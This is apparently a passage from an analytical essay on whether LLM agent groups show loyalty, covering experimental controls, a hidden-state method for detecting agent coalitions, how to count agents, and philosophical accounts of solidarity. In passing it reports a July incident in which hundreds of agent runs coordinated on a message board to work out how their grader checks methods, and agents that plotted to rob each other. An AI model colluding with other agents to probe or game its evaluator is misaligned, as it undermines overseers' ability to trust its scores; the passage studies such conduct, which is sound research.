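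Steering and recognition still make it hard to attribute loyalty to the agents themselves. A simple control for steering is to delete the suspect sentence, then replace it with its opposite, as the team did with the fake news. If agents stay with their group after both changes, the sentence wasn't the cause.

The possibility that a model recognises the game from its training data is harder to deal with. Barrie and Törnberg, who objected that models might be repeating published findings, doubt that disguising a game with strange symbols would help, because the model would still recognise its structure. They want either a completely new game or control over the training data. They also point out that people have a version of this problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

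A model can recognise an experiment without acting on what it knows, so recognition alone doesn't show that a result is spurious. The risk of a spurious result is greatest when the original finding is famous. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention informal tests from early 2024 in which most models, asked about the ultimatum game, said they had based their choices on the published literature. Experiments on group loyalty carry the same risk because Tajfel's result appears in many psychology textbooks.

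One control for agents that merely repeat a well-known experimental result is to change the payoffs so that the result is no longer the right answer. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, built such variants into a set of five test environments. The same control would work for loyalty. Suppose agents A and B belong to Blue, C belongs to Gold, and every point A gives to B takes two points away from Blue. If A is repeating Tajfel's result, it will still give B more than C, but if it wants Blue to do well, it will give B nothing.

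Another control is to test a model that was not trained on the studies. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on old texts, for example from before 1950. Tajfel published his experiments in 1970, so such a model couldn't be repeating them. If it favoured its own group, it could still be imitating people, because its training data would include a great deal about regiments, families and nations.

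The remaining criticism is that a simulation can reproduce a pattern without showing what caused it. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to get the same answers as people do when they multiply, but most people use a different method. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with cooperation, in which groups of agents had an overall level of cooperation similar to that of human groups, but the individual agents didn't behave like individual people.

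In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) propose testing causes by adding one sentence describing a behaviour to every agent's profile and comparing the result with an otherwise identical run. They repeat this with different models and wordings, then read the logs to check that events happened in the right order. Of the 23 sentences they tested, 12 had a clear effect in the predicted direction.

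The logs ruled out explanations that the totals alone would have supported. In a simulation of how generosity spreads, some rules changed contributions in the first round, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so spreading couldn't have caused the change. Different wordings of a dislike of inequality also moved contributions in opposite directions.

If agents make more sacrifices when told to be loyal, the instruction works, but this doesn't show that agents are loyal without it. A better test of loyalty would keep the model, history and stakes the same and change only whether the agents in need belong to the same group as the agent being tested. That agent should also have a good chance of finishing its own task, gain nothing by helping, and see no record of others making sacrifices. If it still gave up more for its own group under several wordings of the prompt, loyalty would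 be the best explanation left.

### Looking for coalitions inside the agents

Researchers with access to a model can look for evidence in its hidden states as well as its behaviour. Hidden states are the numbers inside the network as it processes its input. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, use them to look for subgroups whose members are more closely connected to each other than to the other agents.

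The method starts with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information of X and Y is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose agents A and B each have an internal unit that is on half the time. If the two units always match, we can infer the state of one from the other, and they share 1 bit. If they match 90 per cent of the time, they share about 0.53 bits. If they match half the time, as they would by chance, they share none.

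Berg and colleagues calculate how much information each pair of agents shares and draw a network in which pairs that share more have stronger links. They then look for the best place to cut the network in two. Suppose agents A and B share 0.5 bits, C and D share 0.5 bits, and every other pair shares 0.1 bits.

| Split | Total strength of the links cut | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|
| A, B from C, D | 0.4 | 0.57 |
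| A from B, C, D | 0.7 | 1.33 |
| A, C from B, D | 1.2 | 1.71 |

The normalised cut divides the strength of the cut links by the total strength of all the links held by the agents on one side, does the same for the other side, and adds the results. This stops the method from separating just one poorly connected agent from the rest. The split with the lowest value is the most likely boundary, which here separates A and B from C and D. Large groups have too many possible splits to check, so the researchers use an approximation from linear algebra that gives each agent a positive or negative number, and the sign determines which side the agent is on.

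One test of the method used twelve reinforcement-learning agents in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. Agents earned reward by choosing the same action as their group, with a bonus for matching their partner. The method separated one group cleanly from the others in four of five runs, and repeatedly splitting the resulting parts identified all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups during training, their rewards soon recovered, but the method still detected the new membership in all five runs.

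For comparison, the researchers trained each agent separately to copy a fixed rule assigned to its group. Members of a group agreed 98.4 per cent of the time, although they had never interacted. Sorting the agents by behaviour found three groups, but the new method found no meaningful boundary, provided that each agent received different random inputs during the measurement.

Berg and colleagues conclude that the method detects real connections between agents and not just similar behaviour. Their comparison doesn't fully support this. In the main test, members of a group received the same target as part of their input, and these simple networks exchanged no messages, so the shared target is enough to explain the shared information. Giving every agent separate random inputs would have removed that shared information from any networks of this kind, even those that had learned together. A fairer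 comparison would give strangers the same targets as teammates and test whether the method could tell them apart.

The test with a language model was further from real groups because no agents were interacting. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, read short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and the researchers treated its hidden state at each name as an agent. The method recovered the teams that the texts described. When the team labels conflicted with who was working with whom, the recovered teams matched the labels. These results show how one model represents a story about teams.

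Even a perfect version of the method wouldn't detect allegiance. Two units that are always in opposite states share 1 bit, the same as two that always match, so opponents can be as closely connected as allies. The chasers and explorers in Zhang and colleagues' grid world shared patterns of activity because the chasers were hunting the explorers. Allegiance depends on what an agent does when its interests conflict with its group's, which mutual information doesn't measure. Berg and colleagues recommend the method for flagging groups that deserve a closer look, not for detecting collusion or intent.

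It would also have trouble with a thousand copies of one model all reading the same message board. If every pair shared about the same amount of information, no split would be much better than another.

### How many agents there are

It is also unclear whether a thousand copies of one model are a group. The attack in July involved about 700 agents if each run counts as one agent, or two if all runs with the same weights count as one.

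Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, count a group of agents as a society only if each member has an objective that it could pursue even against the others or the system as a whole. The objectives can be identical, as when every trader in a market wants to make money. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that exist only to produce one piece of software do not meet this condition, so the whole system counts as the smallest unit that acts independently.

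By this test, the July agents were many separate agents. Each had its own task and could pass while the others failed, and agent 49903 dropped out of a shared experiment to protect its own result. Lee and colleagues also require common rules, independent decision-making and large numbers of agents interacting over time, and they think no existing system fully meets all of these conditions.

We should count runs when working out who gained and who lost, because each run had its own score, but count models when judging how AI systems in general behave. Seven hundred runs of two models can show fairly precisely how those models behave in one situation, but they are poor evidence about any third model. The July runs also read each other's messages, so they weren't 700 independent tests.

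Counting by weights alone would also miss that a group of copies can behave differently from a single copy with the same weights. Flint and colleagues found that large groups of copies settled on words that a single copy didn't prefer.

One explanation of the July incident is that the agents had only a weak boundary between self and other. On this view, human intelligence is firmly bounded, while the intelligence of AI agents is "liquid" and can flow into whatever purpose is at hand. The argument is that developers reward an agent's success, but the reward changes the model that produced the agent's text, and nothing in this process teaches a run to separate its own work sharply from another's. When a run reads a message from another agent that doesn't conflict with its task, it may continue the work as if it were its own.

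Altruism requires one party to give something up for another's benefit, so it would make no sense if there were no boundary at all between agents. Suppose agent A uses one request to save agent B three. A is altruistic if the two are separate, but if they are one agent, that agent has saved itself two requests overall, which is efficient rather than generous. Similarly, an agent that ended one of its runs to help the others would be like a person who drops one job application to spend more time on nine better ones.

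The July agents don't fit the extreme version. They gave themselves names, set up separate inboxes and signed their messages. KAM1196A's reluctance to risk its own run would be odd if it had regarded the others' successes as its own. GPT-5.6 agents in the home experiment plotted to rob each other. Agents like these could still have a weaker boundary between self and others than a person does, and its strength could vary with the situation.

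Sacrifices alone can't show whether an agent cares about another agent or fails to distinguish itself from it. Suppose agent A must end either its own run, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or agent B's, which has a 60 per cent chance. A selfish agent would end B's run. An agent with no sense of self would end its own, but so would an altruist that cares about both agents equally. Mistakes would be more informative. If A only weakly distinguishes itself from B, it should sometimes report B's work as its own, or carry on with B's task after reading B's notes, even when it gains nothing by doing so.

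### Three philosophical accounts of one sacrifice

Suppose agent A does an experiment because the result will help the other agents, even though the experiment is certain to end A's own run. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed for this to be an act of solidarity.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a suitably organised group can be an agent in its own right. It needs representations of how things are, aims for how they should be, and the capacity to act on both, but it doesn't need feelings. Organisation matters because simple voting can leave a group with inconsistent views. Suppose three agents agree that an experiment is worth running if and only if the grader checks methods and the experiment would reveal how it checks them. If one agent accepts both conditions and the other two each accept a different one, the majority accepts each condition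 but votes against the experiment.

| | Does the grader check methods? | Would the experiment reveal how? | Run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a group can accept each of two reasons for running an experiment while a majority also rejects the experiment. To be consistent, the group needs a procedure, such as voting on the reasons and accepting what follows. The group will then sometimes adopt a plan that most members oppose, which is why List and Pettit think a group's attitudes can't simply be inferred from its members' attitudes.

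If the group had such a procedure and chose the experiment, A's final act would be partly the group's. But the group would have sacrificed one of its members, not itself, and A might have complied only because others insisted. The July message board as a whole probably wasn't a group agent, since it had no settled way of forming a common view and ran largely on individual agents' assignments and persuasion. The small team that restored a missing file by following its ownership rule came closer to being one.

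We take what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance when we treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what such an agent would do. Dennett argues that if these predictions are reliable, and we would miss a real pattern without the stance, then the thing has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, and nothing more has to be true of its internal workings.

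On Dennett's account, an agent is loyal if calling it loyal helps us predict what it will do. We should expect a loyal agent to make sacrifices even when its own prospects are good, to refuse offers to switch sides, and to treat its own group differently from strangers. A simpler description better predicts what the July agents did: they wanted to understand the grader, and they took risks when they thought they had little to lose. Dennett's account would let us call some future group loyal without settling whether its members feel anything, but we would have to withdraw the word if the predictions failed.

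Other accounts hold that solidarity requires feeling. On this view, a comrade is pained by the others' losses and glad when they succeed, and someone who makes sacrifices for them with complete indifference is useful but hasn't shown solidarity. Unlike the other accounts, this view can explain why we might see no solidarity among a company's staff even when the company has organised them to help each other reliably. One objection is that people often stay loyal when they are exhausted or numb. Defenders can answer that a loyal person only needs to be capable of the feeling, not to have it at every moment.

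A's sacrifice can't show that it has the capacity to feel. KAM1196A wrote about its gut feeling, but a model trained on human writing could do so whether or not it felt anything. Someone who thinks solidarity requires feeling should therefore leave open whether A showed solidarity.
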